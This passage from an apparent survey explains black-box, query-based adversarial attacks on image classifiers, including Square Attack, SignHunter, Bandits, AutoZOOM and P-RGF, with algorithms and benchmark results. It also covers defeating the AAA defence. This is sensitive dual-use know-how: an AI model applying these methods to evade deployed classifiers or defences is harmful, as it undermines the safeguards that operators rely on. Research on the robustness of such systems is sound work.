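3. When no positive gain is left, the attack tests in the same way whether any flipped block should return to −ε.
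4. After all the batches, it splits every block into four and repeats the search on the finer grid.

Remeasuring only the top block saves most of the queries. This shortcut is exact if the loss is submodular, meaning that a block's gain can only shrink as the attack flips more blocks. A classifier's loss isn't submodular, and Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel counterexample in which flipping the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 before the first is flipped and by 1.43 afterwards. In such a case, the old gain would understate the block's value, and the attack might pass over it. The damage seems small in practice, since the local search ended with slightly higher losses than white-box PGD in a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

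On Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 98.5% of images within 10,000 queries. The median was 237 queries, slightly more than the 192 needed to measure every coarse block once. Measuring every block on finer grids would soon take too many queries, since a grid of 4 by 4 blocks already has 12,288 of them. On the images that NES also broke, the parsimonious attack averaged 376 queries, less than a quarter of the NES average.

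SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2020), also moves from large blocks to small ones, but does not rank them. It flips all the signs together, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping every flip that helps. For example, take an image with four values and a margin of 0.18. Suppose raising the values by ε changes the margin by +0.08, +0.05, −0.04 and +0.03 respectively, and lowering them by ε has the opposite effects.

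| Query | Proposal | Signs | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | + + + + | 0.30 | |
| 2 | flip all | − − − − | 0.06 | keep |
| 3 | flip first half | + + − − | 0.32 | undo |
| 4 | flip second half | − − + + | 0.04 | keep |
| 5 | flip first value | + − + + | 0.20 | undo |
| 6 | flip second value | − + + + | 0.14 | undo |
| 7 | flip third value | − − − + | 0.12 | undo |
| 8 | flip fourth value | − − + − | −0.02 | keep, attack succeeds |

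The last row is the best of the 16 corners. A full pass over n values takes 2n queries if n is a power of two, and it always ends at the best corner if the loss is linear.

Flipping the values one at a time from the same start would have found that corner in five queries. The coarse flips help an attacker who can stop early. If the original margin had been 0.10 instead of 0.18, the second query would have succeeded. With 10,000 queries, an attacker who flips one value at a time can test less than 4% of the values in an Inception v3 image, while SignHunter changes all of them from the start. Coarse flips work if neighbouring values tend to need the same sign, which they often do because image gradients are roughly constant over small regions.

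### Square Attack

The blocks of the parsimonious attack and SignHunter have fixed positions. Andriushchenko and colleagues let the position vary. Under an L-infinity budget, their Square Attack works as follows:

1. The attack covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it sets each colour channel to +ε or −ε at random and queries the result.
2. It takes the side length of the next square from a schedule and places the square at a random position.
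3. For each colour channel, it draws one random sign and moves all the values in the square to +ε or −ε from the original image. It clips any value that leaves the valid colour range.
4. It queries the changed image and keeps the square if the margin loss is lower than the best so far. Otherwise it restores the previous values.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the target model misclassifies the image or the query budget runs out.

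The perturbation is always at a corner of the box, so it changes each colour value by the full budget unless the value reaches black or full brightness first. Unlike SimBA, the attack can correct a poor choice, because a later square may cover the same pixels with different signs.

The schedule starts with squares that cover 5% of the image. For a limit of 10,000 iterations, the attack halves this share at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, 25 and 18 during the first 200 iterations, and to 3 at the end. The attack makes fast progress with large squares and then refines the result with small ones, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. The starting share is the only setting to tune. In a test on ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on every image with each starting share tried from 1.25%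 to 40%, and averaged fewer than 140 queries.

The L2 version picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the norm this frees for a stronger pattern in the other, so the total L2 norm stays at the limit.

### Why squares suit convolutional networks

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters, for example 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights and adds the results. A perturbation has its largest possible effect on one of these sums only if it covers the whole window. If a×b is the size of the changed rectangle and s×s the size of the filter, the number of windows inside the rectangle is

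(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1)

If an attack changes 36 pixels, a 3 by 3 filter fits entirely inside the changed area at 16 positions when the pixels form a 6 by 6 square, 14 when they form a 4 by 9 rectangle, and 10 when they form a 3 by 12 rectangle. It fits at none when the pixels form a single line or are scattered. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square gives the most positions when the number of changed pixels is a square number.

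They also explain why the whole square should have one sign per colour channel. If the gradient is roughly constant inside a square h pixels wide, the effects of all h² pixels add up. With independent signs for each pixel, most of the effects cancel and their sum grows only in proportion to h. For a square 50 pixels wide, using one sign therefore makes the total effect about 50 times larger.

Both arguments are simplified. The first bounds only the first layer's response, and a square with one sign reaches that bound only where the filter's weights share a sign. If the gradient's sign alternated from pixel to pixel, like a chessboard, its values would cancel inside every square with an even side. The convergence proof by Andriushchenko and colleagues covers a variant with independent signs, which performs worse in practice.

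Their experiments support the design more directly. They ran versions of the attack on 1,000 images with ResNet-50, and all of them succeeded on every image:

| Changed pixels | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
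| square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the changed pixels in one region reduces queries far more than making that region exactly square. Starting with stripes mainly helps on easy images, where it cuts the median number of queries by more than half. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Since ConvNeXt-T is also convolutional, convolution alone does not make a network easy to attack. Zheng and colleagues attribute the greater resistance to smoother decision boundaries.

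### Results against gradient estimation

The following figures are for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The means and medians cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | estimation | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 |
| Bandits | estimation | 96.6% | 957 | 218 |
| Parsimonious | search | 98.5% | 722 | 237 |
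| SignHunter | search | 99.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | search | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |

The rows for NES and the parsimonious attack come from Moon and colleagues, who used 10,000 images, and the others from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used 1,000 images and another copy of the network. Small differences between the two groups therefore mean little. The gap between NES and Square Attack is much too large for that to explain. Square Attack also has the lowest mean despite breaking the most images, including hard ones. (Andriushchenko and colleagues had also corrected an error in the Bandits code, which improved its results.)

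The other two networks were easier to attack. On ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on every image with a mean of 73 queries, SignHunter on 99.9% with 129, and Bandits on 98.6% with 727. On VGG-16, the means were 31, 95 and 394, respectively. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so its initial random stripes were enough for at least half of the images.

Square Attack's lead was smaller under an L2 budget of 5. It failed on 7.1% of the Inception v3 images, Bandits on 9.8% and SimBA-DCT on 35.5%. This test is somewhat unfair to SimBA, which is designed to keep perturbations small but has no fixed limit on their size. On the images where all three attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

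### Changing only a few pixels

*Sparse* attacks limit the number of changed pixels, often letting each one take any colour, so they must find the right pixels to change. BruSLeAttack, by Vo and colleagues (2024), learns which pixels to choose. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, it keeps a mask that marks the pixels to change and updates the mask by Bayesian inference, revising its estimate of which pixels matter as new scores come in.

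GreedyPixel, by Wang and colleagues, visits pixels one by one, in an order set by the size of their gradients on a substitute model. It can move each of a pixel's three colour values to ε above or below the original, which gives eight combinations. The attack queries all eight and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin loss. Visiting every pixel once takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels.

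Wang and colleagues tested GreedyPixel with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 20,000 queries per image. The attack succeeded on all of the CIFAR-10 images, with a mean of 1,997 queries. On ImageNet, where 20,000 queries reach only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, it succeeded on 84.7% of images against VGG-19, 60.0% against ResNet-50 and 37.8% against a vision transformer. Raising the limit to 100,000 queries increased the rate on ResNet-50 to 98.1%. Using the substitute to order the pixels helped only a little, since the attack still succeeded on 54.9% of images within 20,000 queries when the order was random. It succeeded on 86.1% when the order was based on the target model's own gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot have.

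The mean on ResNet-50 was 13,152 queries, which seems to include each failed image at the full 20,000. The means that Wang and colleagues report for different limits are consistent only if failures are counted this way. Under the usual convention, the mean would be about 8,600. It is also hard to compare with the Square Attack results, because Square Attack had a budget three times as large and Wang and colleagues did not run it as a separate competitor.

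GreedyPixel was also compared with BruSLeAttack when the chosen pixels could take any colour, again with a limit of 20,000 queries. BruSLeAttack could change 10 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and 50 in an ImageNet image.

| Target model | BruSLeAttack | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 98.7%, mean 367 | 100%, mean 318 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 99.3%, mean 391 | 99.9%, mean 477 |
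| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 98.0%, mean 913 | 99.9%, mean 980 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 98.6%, mean 1,509 | 100%, mean 1,620 |

BruSLeAttack and GreedyPixel used similar numbers of queries, but GreedyPixel had no fixed limit on the number of pixels it could change. By 980 queries, it had visited about 120 pixels. Changing only a few pixels does not make the change invisible. Thirty people judged 50 ImageNet examples from each attack, and 2 of BruSLeAttack's examples and 20 of GreedyPixel's passed as unaltered. With the budget of 4/255, 49 of GreedyPixel's 50 examples passed.

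Wang and colleagues argue that repeated passes avoid the local minima that trap gradient methods and come close to the best possible perturbation, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. If a whole pass changes nothing, no change to a single pixel would help, but changing two pixels at once still might, so a search over single pixels or blocks can also get stuck in local minima.

### When search beats estimation, and where it stalls

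Search has its clearest advantage on networks with misleading gradients, a problem called *gradient masking*. The loss of such a network may be almost flat around an image, or slope the wrong way, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Estimating the gradient more accurately doesn't help, but a search attack can jump across the misleading region. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit network trained with Logit Squeezing, which is meant as a defence. White-box PGD left the network with 70.6% accuracy after one run and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.6% in one run of up to 20,000 queries, while Bandits left it at 37.3%.

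However, SignHunter left the same network at 65.7% accuracy. A search works only if its proposals suit the task. SignHunter did even worse on another digit network under an L2 budget of 2.5, where it left 94.9% accuracy and Square Attack left 2.4%. The L2 version of SignHunter changes every pixel by the same small amount, so it never makes the concentrated changes that an L2 budget allows.

The parsimonious attack also fails more often when the perturbation budget is small. When Moon and colleagues lowered the L-infinity budget on Inception v3 from 0.05 to 0.01, its success rate fell from 98.5% to 81.3%. White-box PGD still succeeded on 99.5% of images, so adversarial examples existed for nearly all the images on which the search failed within 10,000 queries. The success rates of the gradient-estimation attacks fell by more, to 48.2% for NES and 72.4% for Bandits.

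Search has a smaller advantage over gradient estimation in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. Moon and colleagues' attack reached the target class on 99.9% of images within 100,000 queries, averaging 7,485. On the images where NES also succeeded, it needed 45% as many queries as NES, compared with 23% in the untargeted test. Bandits succeeded on 92.3% of images and averaged 26,421 queries, more than NES. Search's advantage is probably smaller because few coarse changes favour one particular class, so the attack has to reject more proposals and use finer blocks.

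If rounding hides every change in the score, an attack that accepts only lower scores stalls, because it rejects helpful changes along with useless ones. If the attack also accepts ties, it keeps moving, but at random until a change shows up in the score.

The search can also fail when the loss rises where it should fall. Dashtbani and colleagues examine a defence, AAA, that alters the returned scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls in waves. Under the accept-or-reject rule, the search gets stuck in the nearest trough, because every small change appears to raise the loss. Their countermeasure reverses the rule after a set number of consecutive failures, so that the attack accepts changes that raise the loss until it reaches the top of the wave, where it reverses the rule again. They report that this raised the success rate of attacks on the defence by more than 35%.

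## How can a fixed number of queries go further?

NES uses 50 queries to estimate each gradient, takes one step and discards the estimate, though much of that information would still be useful at the next image. An attacker with a fixed query budget can reuse earlier answers, search fewer dimensions, adjust the proposals as the attack proceeds, or focus on the images that are easiest to attack.

### Reusing earlier answers

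Bandits, the attack from *Prior Convictions*, carries its guess v of the gradient from one step to the next, since successive gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They stayed correlated even when each step had an L2 size of 4.0, a typical budget for the whole perturbation. The name comes from bandit optimisation, in which a player chooses an action in each round and learns only the loss for that action. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, and the loss is minus the inner product of the guess and the true gradient, which the attacker can measure with a difference quotient.

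Each round takes two queries. L is the cross-entropy, which the attacker wants to raise, and w and δ are small widths:

1. The attacker draws a random direction u and forms two guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
2. The attacker queries the target model at x + w(v + δu) and x + w(v − δu), which gives the losses L₊ and L₋.
3. The guess moves towards the better of the two: v(next) = v + η · ( L₊ − L₋ ) / δw · u
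4. The image moves one step along v, and the projection returns it to the perturbation budget.

(The printed pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would turn v away from the gradient.)

To first order, L₊ − L₋ equals 2δw times ∇L·u. The guess v cancels, so each round adds a multiple of (∇L·u) u, the usual estimate from one random direction, and v is a running total of these estimates. If the gradient stayed the same, 1,000 queries would give an estimate from 500 directions, compared with 25 in a NES step. But older terms go out of date as the gradient changes. If successive gradients had a cosine of 0.9 and each step turned the gradient in an unrelated direction, the current gradient would have a cosine of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, with the one from ten steps earlier.

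That update is for an L2 budget. Under an L-infinity budget, each entry of v is in effect the hyperbolic tangent of its running total, which levels off at −1 and 1. Adding 0.5 to the total three times takes an entry from 0 to 0.46, then 0.76, then 0.91. The attack then changes the image in the direction given by the signs of v.

Bandits also uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Averaging the true gradient over square tiles left it pointing in a fairly similar direction, even when the tiles were large. The attack therefore keeps one value per colour channel for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels. *Prior Convictions* also tested whether a few large entries made up most of the gradient, which would let compressed sensing recover it from few measurements. It found no such sparsity in pixels, wavelets or principal components.

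The following results are for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with at most 10,000 queries. The "shared" columns give the mean over the images that NES attacked successfully.

| Attack | L-infinity failures | Mean queries | Shared | L2 failures | Mean queries | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| Bandits without tiles | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
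| Bandits with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Reusing gradients roughly halved the failures under L-infinity and cut queries on the shared images by 30%. It helped less under L2, where most of the improvement came from the tiles. The attack depends on its settings, which *Prior Convictions* tuned on Inception v3 and reused for other networks. On VGG-16 under an L2 budget, Bandits failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%, and they used almost the same average number of queries on the shared images.

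Bandits does worse in targeted attacks. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) found that it succeeded on 88% of ImageNet images using an average of 51,745 queries, while NES succeeded on every image with 18,797. Moon and colleagues had also found Bandits slower than NES in their targeted test.

### Searching fewer dimensions

Dividing an Inception v3 image into tiles of 6 by 6 pixels leaves 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values to estimate. By the q/d argument, 50 perpendicular directions capture 50/7,500 of the gradient's squared length, so the estimate has a cosine of about 0.08 with the true gradient. Without tiles, the cosine is 0.014 for this image size and 0.018 for a 224-pixel image. Progress grows with the squared cosine, so each step on Inception v3 would make about 36 times as much progress with tiles.

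This assumes that the gradient lies wholly in the *subspace*, the set of patterns that the tiles can form. If c is the cosine between the gradient and its projection onto a k-dimensional subspace, the share that q directions capture is c²q/k instead of q/k. With c = 0.5, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient would be 0.04. Restricting the search to a subspace beats searching at full resolution only if c² is larger than k/d, which for the tiles means a c above 0.17. A random subspace has a c² of k/d on average, so choosing one at random gains nothing on average.

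A subspace can also leave out every successful perturbation, however well the attacker searches it. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, measured this loss by running a white-box attack with true gradients on 224-pixel images. They allowed only the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform:

| Share of frequencies kept in each direction | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared change, relative to all frequencies |
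|---|---|---|---|
| all | 150,528 | 100% | 1 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 5.8 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 5.6 |

At 2,352 dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the L2 change was about 1.6 times as large. At 147 dimensions, it found no adversarial perturbation for nearly half of the images.

To sample low-frequency noise, the attacker picks random coefficients for the low-frequency waves, sets the rest to zero and applies the inverse transform. This noise fooled ResNet-50 most often when it used an eighth of the frequencies in each direction, and least often when it used all of them. Using it in NES halved the number of queries, and the targeted attack took a median of about 12,000 queries. It also cut the number of queries for the boundary attack, a decision-based method, to a quarter.

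The best share of frequencies varies between images, so for the boundary attack Guo and colleagues started several runs per image, with shares from 1/4 to 1/32, and repeatedly dropped the least successful half. Even a share of 1/4 reduces the dimensions sixteenfold, so the number of queries fell by much less than the number of dimensions.

According to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), restricting perturbations to low frequencies hinders an attack only if the perturbation budget is large enough for the attack to succeed consistently without the restriction. Otherwise, the restriction speeds up the search, especially against defended models, because adversarial training removes fewer of their weaknesses at low frequencies. Later score-based attacks still use the restriction. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), which can target several of the top-ranked labels at once, gives an example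 with 9,408 dimensions for a 224-pixel image.

*AutoZOOM* searches over a small array δ′, which a decoder D turns into a full perturbation, so the changed image is x + D(δ′). The decoder can be a simple resizer like ZOO's or half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The attacker trains the autoencoder on separate unlabelled images, which takes no queries.

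AutoZOOM uses one random direction per step, which takes two queries, until its first successful attack. It then averages over more directions to shrink the perturbation, although using more than four brought little benefit. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget can skip this second stage.

In a targeted test on 50 ImageNet images, all the attacks searched the same reduced space, with 1.15% of the original dimensions:

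| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO with resizer | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO with autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM with resizer | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

AutoZOOM therefore uses more than 99% fewer queries than ZOO mainly because it changes all the values at once in a random direction. Its perturbations were about three times as large as ZOO's at first success, although it succeeded on images where ZOO failed.

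In a separate test without the decoder, AutoZOOM did not succeed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the autoencoder saved only 35–40% of the queries, although it cut the dimensions to a quarter and a sixteenth, respectively. The resizer did nearly as well as the autoencoder on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, where it needed 624 queries compared with the autoencoder's 259.

In Suya and colleagues' targeted ImageNet test, AutoZOOM succeeded on 95.4% of images and used 42,310 queries per image, more than twice as many as NES. Suya and colleagues had adapted AutoZOOM from an L2 to an L-infinity budget by clipping, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

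### Adapting the proposals during the attack

Square Attack halves the area of its squares at fixed fractions of the query budget. By query 450, an attack planned for 500 queries has halved the area eight times, while one planned for 5,000 has halved it three times. The attacker has to choose the budget in advance, and the schedule is the same for easy and hard images.

Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the schedule with a learned *controller*. This small network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, sets the width of the next square. One of its inputs is the number of queries so far, on a logarithmic scale. The other is a running success rate:

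R = γ · R(previous) + (1 − γ) · r / 0.25

Here r is 1 if the latest square improved the loss and 0 if not, and γ sets how quickly old results lose weight. Dividing by 0.25 puts R on a similar scale to the first input.

A second controller chooses the signs for the three colour channels. It tracks a success rate for each of the eight sign combinations to favour those that have worked recently, but keeps a minimum probability for each. The position of the square remains random.

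Yatsura and colleagues trained both controllers on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose gradients they could compute, using 1,000 images and 1,000 queries per image. They adjusted the controllers so that each new square would raise the attack's loss as much as possible. This training is greedy because it ignores how a square affects later steps. The finished attack, Meta Square Attack, needs only scores. Its controllers receive no pixels or class labels, so they can work on other networks and datasets. The trained controllers keep the squares large for longer when many proposals succeed.

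Yatsura and colleagues compared Meta Square Attack with the better of two hand-made schedules on 16 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. The gain is the reduction in the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, in percentage points:

| Query budget | Mean gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
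| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

A good schedule therefore matters most when queries are scarce. The size controller accounts for most of the gain. On one of these models, after 500 queries, it reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 76.9%, and adding the colour controller made no further difference. After 5,000 queries, only the colour controller still helped, lowering accuracy by 0.4 points.

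The gain was much larger in targeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, which classified 77.3% of the images correctly before the attack. After 1,000 queries, the original Square Attack had moved 2.2% of all images to the target class, and Meta Square Attack had moved 25.3%. Part of this difference may come from a weak baseline, since the original attack started with squares covering 1% of the image. Yatsura and colleagues did not include the other hand-made schedule, which starts with much larger squares and had closed most of the gap at 500 queries in untargeted attacks on defended ImageNet networks.

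### Dividing queries among images

Some attackers have many images and need only some of them to succeed. Suya and colleagues call this a *batch attack*. Their hybrid method begins with a white-box attack on several pretrained local models. The attacker submits the resulting image, the *candidate*, to the target model. If the candidate transfers, the attack on that image has used one query. If not, NES or AutoZOOM continues from the candidate, within the same perturbation budget around the original image. The local models supply only the starting point and, in the batch attack, a ranking of the images.

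The table lists the number of queries per adversarial example, including queries used on images where the attack failed. The attacks on the ordinary networks were targeted, and those on the CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks were untargeted.

| Target model | Attack | Candidates that transfer | Cost from original image | Cost from candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 |
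| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet | NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| resistant CIFAR-10 | NES | 10.1% | 7,371 | 7,317 |
| resistant CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 |

(Suya and colleagues state a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, but the averages show that the actual limit was higher.)

Starting from a candidate that had failed to transfer also saved queries. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, NES needed an average of 934 queries from such a candidate, compared with 1,632 from the original image. Ordinary local models hardly helped against the resistant network, but adversarially trained ones raised the transfer rate to 40.7% and cut queries by 21% for AutoZOOM and 32% for NES. Against the ordinary network, the adversarially trained models worked worse than ordinary ones, so the attacker has to know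 which kind of network the target is or test a few images first.

The attacker can also choose which images to attack first. This matters because costs vary widely. Among the ImageNet images whose candidates did not transfer, the cheapest tenth needed 1,522 queries on average, while the mean over all images was 14,828. The attacker cannot know these costs beforehand, so Suya and colleagues estimate them in two phases:

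1. They rank the images by how many local models the candidate fools, and then by how few steps the white-box attack needed. They submit every candidate once, in this order.
2. They rank the remaining images by the target model's margin loss on the candidate, which they already know from the first phase. They run the full attack on the images with the lowest loss first.

The attack stops as soon as it has succeeded on the required share of the batch, which had 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. All the figures are for the AutoZOOM-based hybrid attack.

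| Share of the batch | Resistant CIFAR-10, ranked | Resistant CIFAR-10, random order | ImageNet, ranked | ImageNet, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 24,054 | 28 | 15,046 |
| 2% | 54 | 49,372 | 39 | 45,136 |
| 5% | 218 | 125,327 | 18,351 | 135,406 |
| 10% | 826 | 251,917 | 78,844 | 285,855 |

The random-order figures exaggerate the benefit of ranking because the attacker in that baseline finishes the full attack on one image before submitting the next candidate. If the attacker instead submits every candidate once in random order, breaking 1% of the CIFAR-10 batch takes 101 queries. Most of the saving comes from trying the one-query attack on every image first, and ranking then reduces the 101 queries to 20. The jump in the ImageNet column also comes from full attacks, which are needed to break 5% of the images because only about three of the 100 candidates transfer.

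Ranking works less well without local candidates. When AutoZOOM started from the original ImageNet images, it needed 32,490 queries to break the first image if the images were ranked by the target model's loss, compared with 22,178 in random order. However, ranking took 39% fewer queries than random order to break 10% of the batch.

### When to give up on an image

An attacker with a total budget can limit the queries for each image and move on when the limit is reached. Let T be the number of queries that an attack needs on an image and m the limit. The expected cost of one adversarial example is

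average of min(T, m) / share of images with T ≤ m

Take the earlier example, in which six out of ten images need 100 queries and the other four need 5,000:

| Limit per image | Mean queries per image | Success rate | Queries per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 167 |
| 1,000 | 460 | 60% | 767 |
| 5,000 | 2,060 | 100% | 2,060 |

With 100,000 queries and plenty of images, an attack limited to 100 queries per image produces 600 adversarial examples, while one limited to 5,000 produces about 49. A limit of 1,000 wastes queries on hard images and breaks none of them. If there are only 500 images, a first pass with a limit of 100 uses half the queries and breaks 300 images. The remaining 50,000 queries are enough to break about ten of the hard images, provided the attack can resume where it stopped.

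A total query budget therefore favours attacks that succeed quickly on some images, even if they fail on most. On ImageNet, 3.4% of the local candidates transferred, or one success per 29 queries. NES needed 14,430 queries per success, so an attacker with unlimited images and no preference among them would submit only local candidates.

If the service limits the queries for each image separately, queries saved on an easy image cannot be used on a hard one, so the best attack is the one with the highest success rate at that limit. At 500 queries, Meta Square Attack clearly outperforms the hand-made schedules, but at 5,000 the schedules do almost as well. Meta Square Attack's controller works without being given the query budget, so it also suits an attacker who may stop at any time.

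An attacker who must succeed on one particular image needs an attack that still makes progress after thousands of queries. A small subspace is risky because it may contain no successful perturbation. ZOO avoids this limit by gradually moving to finer grids, while keeping most of the early reduction in queries.

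## How does a substitute model guide the queries?

The batch attack of Suya and colleagues used local models only to choose a starting image and to rank the images. A local model can also guide every later query. Computing its gradient at the current image requires no queries to the target, and this gradient usually points partly in the same direction as the target's gradient.

### Why a partly correct direction helps

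Transfer alone works much better in untargeted than in targeted attacks. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested untargeted examples made on a single substitute with TIMI, a white-box attack designed for transfer. Five ImageNet networks each misclassified between 44% and 69% of these examples. For targeted attacks with a related method, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) cites a transfer rate of about 20% at best, and only 3.4% of Suya and colleagues' targeted ImageNet candidates transferred.

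An untargeted example succeeds if it pushes the target model's internal features in any direction that leads out of the correct class. A targeted example has to reach one specific class out of 999, and the boundaries of that class may differ between the target model and the substitute. An attacker who relies on transfer alone also gets no feedback to correct the perturbation.

With feedback from the target model, even a substitute gradient that aligns poorly with the true gradient is useful. If the cosine between the two is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, the substitute's gradient captures 0.1², or 1%, of the true gradient's squared length. On average, q random directions in d dimensions capture q/d of it, so for an image with 150,528 values an attacker would need about 1,505 random directions to match the substitute. An estimate from 50 random directions captures 0.033%. The guaranteed progress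 of a step is proportional to the squared cosine, so a step along the substitute's gradient guarantees about 30 times as much progress as a step along that estimate.

The substitute's error does not average out, however. If the substitute's and target's gradients stayed the same, the cosine between them would still be 0.1 after a thousand steps, whereas averaging the 5,775 random pairs of the median NES attack would give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.15. The attacker therefore needs queries to correct this error, though using the substitute only for the starting point can still save many. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) started SignFlip, a decision-based attack, from a perturbation made with a substitute. This cut the average number of queries on a ResNet-50 from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images took 12 or fewer.

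### How much weight should the substitute get?

P-RGF, or prior-guided random gradient-free estimation, mixes the substitute's gradient with random directions. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) derive the best mixture from the cosine between the substitute's gradient and the target model's true gradient. The attack estimates this cosine with a few queries.

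Let g be the true gradient and v the substitute's gradient, both scaled to length 1, and let α = g·v be their cosine. Each query direction is

u = √λ v + √(1 − λ) w

where w is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the substitute, to 1, which uses nothing else. As in the plain method, the estimate ĝ is the average of (g·u)u over q directions. Only its direction matters, so the attacker may multiply it by any number b. The expected squared error is then

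E‖g − bĝ‖² = 1 − 2b E(g·ĝ) + b² E‖ĝ‖²

At the best b, the error is 1 − S, where S is the share of the squared gradient that the estimate captures:

S = ( E(g·ĝ) )² / E‖ĝ‖²

Both expectations follow from the definition of u. Its random part has an average squared product with g of (1 − α²)/(d − 1), because the part of g perpendicular to v spreads evenly over the remaining d − 1 dimensions. This gives

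E(g·ĝ) = A = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(d − 1)

E‖ĝ‖² = A/q + (1 − 1/q) B, with B = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(d − 1)²

The term A/q comes from each direction multiplied by itself, and the term in B from pairs of different directions. Maximising S over λ gives three cases:

- If α² is at most 1/(d + 2q − 2), the best λ is 0, since the substitute is worse than a random direction.
- If α² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2), the best λ is 1.
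- In between, λ = (1 − α²)( α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1 ) / ( 2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1 ).

With d = 150,528 and q = 50, λ reaches 1 at a cosine of only 0.026. At a cosine of 0.1, P-RGF therefore follows the substitute's gradient alone and skips the 50 random queries. It would mix in random directions only if the attacker used more than about 760 queries per step.

At a cosine of 0.02, the best λ is about 0.025. The estimate then captures 0.047% of the squared gradient, compared with 0.040% for the substitute alone and 0.033% for random directions alone. By the projection argument for orthonormal directions, a better use of the 50 queries is to measure v once and 49 random directions perpendicular to it, which would capture 0.073%.

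The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it. A query at x and another a short distance along v give the slope along v, which equals α times the length of the true gradient. To estimate that length, the attack measures the slopes along ten random directions. On average, a squared slope equals the squared length divided by d, so the attack multiplies the mean of the ten squared slopes by d and takes the square root. The result is typically off by about a fifth. The length changes slowly, so P-RGF measures it only every ten steps.

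Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF in untargeted attacks with a ResNet-152 as the substitute and at most 10,000 queries. The L2 budget was √(0.001d), about 16.4 on Inception v3, more than three times the budget of 5 in the Square Attack test. The table gives the mean number of queries. Every attack in it succeeded on at least 97.7% of images.

| Target model | Random directions | P-RGF | Random directions with tiles | P-RGF with tiles |
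|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

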